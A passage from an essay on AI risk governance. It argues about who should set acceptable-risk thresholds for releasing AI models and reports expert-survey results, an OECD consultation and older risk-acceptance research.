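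If the choice is political, the people who might be harmed have a claim to take part in it. Unlike customers, bystanders such as hospital patients can't refuse the risk. A developer that accepts that risk on their behalf and keeps most of the revenue is in a weak position to call the exchange fair.

People often impose risks on each other without asking. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians, but the public accepts driving under speed limits, licences and compulsory insurance that elected governments chose, and most people who bear the risk also benefit from roads. The comparison is a good argument against requiring everyone's individual consent to the release of an AI system, which would give each person a veto and prevent almost any release. It doesn't support letting developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, because drivers don't set their own speed limits.

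Elections are also an imperfect form of consent. A majority can vote for a risk that falls mainly on a minority, so a fair system would need to protect that minority, for example with HSE's stricter limit for risks that people have not chosen. And a model released in California can harm people in Kenya or Britain, who have no vote there. Byrne wrote that his committee needs evidence to judge the risks "faced by our country and constituents", but an American company can currently refuse when British politicians ask for it.

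### What experts and the public say

The best available evidence on who should set limits is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part in September and October 2024. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI policy experts, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). All questions were optional, and about 127 people answered the ones on who should set thresholds.

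| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | +1.08 |

The first of these was the least popular of all 98 statements. The experts preferred panels that would include governments, companies, academics, civil society groups and people whom AI might harm. They also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). To check whether a system has crossed a threshold, they preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

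Respondents from the private sector were less supportive of some outside checks. On average, they rated the idea that a company should tell an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold at 0.5, compared with 1.33 among all other respondents. Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so the exact gap is uncertain.

The preference for panels doesn't settle how a panel should decide. If it has to be unanimous, a company on it can block any limit it dislikes. If a majority decides, the outcome depends on how many seats each group gets, and someone has to allocate them. The experts also didn't want a risk threshold to decide a release automatically. Their average answer on whether a model that exceeds a threshold should always stay off the market was 0.00, mainly because they distrusted the estimates.

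The experts also ranked the groups that should advise on thresholds, putting academic and research institutions first (1.43) and the general public last (0.66). The people most affected by the risks scored 1.04. About a quarter of the respondents were academics. Some participants worried that the public knows too little about the technology. That is a good reason not to decide how to test a model by public vote, but a weaker reason to ignore people's views on how much risk they would accept for which benefits.

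Schuett and colleagues also report on a public consultation that the OECD ran on its website from July to October 2024. It asked six open questions and drew 45 participants, at least three of whom also took the expert survey. Twelve participants stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight stressed consulting the public. The participants followed AI policy closely enough to find the page and write an answer, so the consultation is useful for its arguments but provides almost no evidence of what the public would accept. The survey and the consultation also took place before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

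Older research shows how hard it is to find out what risks the public would accept. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, who later proposed safety goals for reactors, estimated from people's behaviour that they tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from imposed ones with similar benefits. By that reasoning, society should allow far less risk to a hospital patient than to the customer who chose to use the model. But behaviour is a poor guide to consent, since a miner may take a dangerous job because there is no other work in town. In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked a group of people in Oregon directly, and the group considered the existing risks of many activities too high. The experts in the 2024 survey were neutral about basing AI limits on everyday behaviour (−0.02).

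In a simple poll on AI, few people would have a settled opinion on whether the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack should be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and their answers might depend on which number the pollster mentioned first. A better method would be to choose a few hundred people at random, pay them to spend several weekends with experts who disagree, and then ask them about specific choices, such as the two settings of the hacking filter. Running several such panels separately would show whether they gave similar answers. Organisers could also recruit extra people from the groups that would bear most of the harm, and report their answers separately.

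That would be good evidence of what informed people want, but not of whose wishes should prevail. If hospital staff still wanted the stricter filter and programmers the looser one, another study would not resolve the disagreement. A legislature could choose between the two filters and answer to voters for its choice, but people in other countries who would bear some of the risk would not have the same say. Only an agreement between governments could begin to give it to them.
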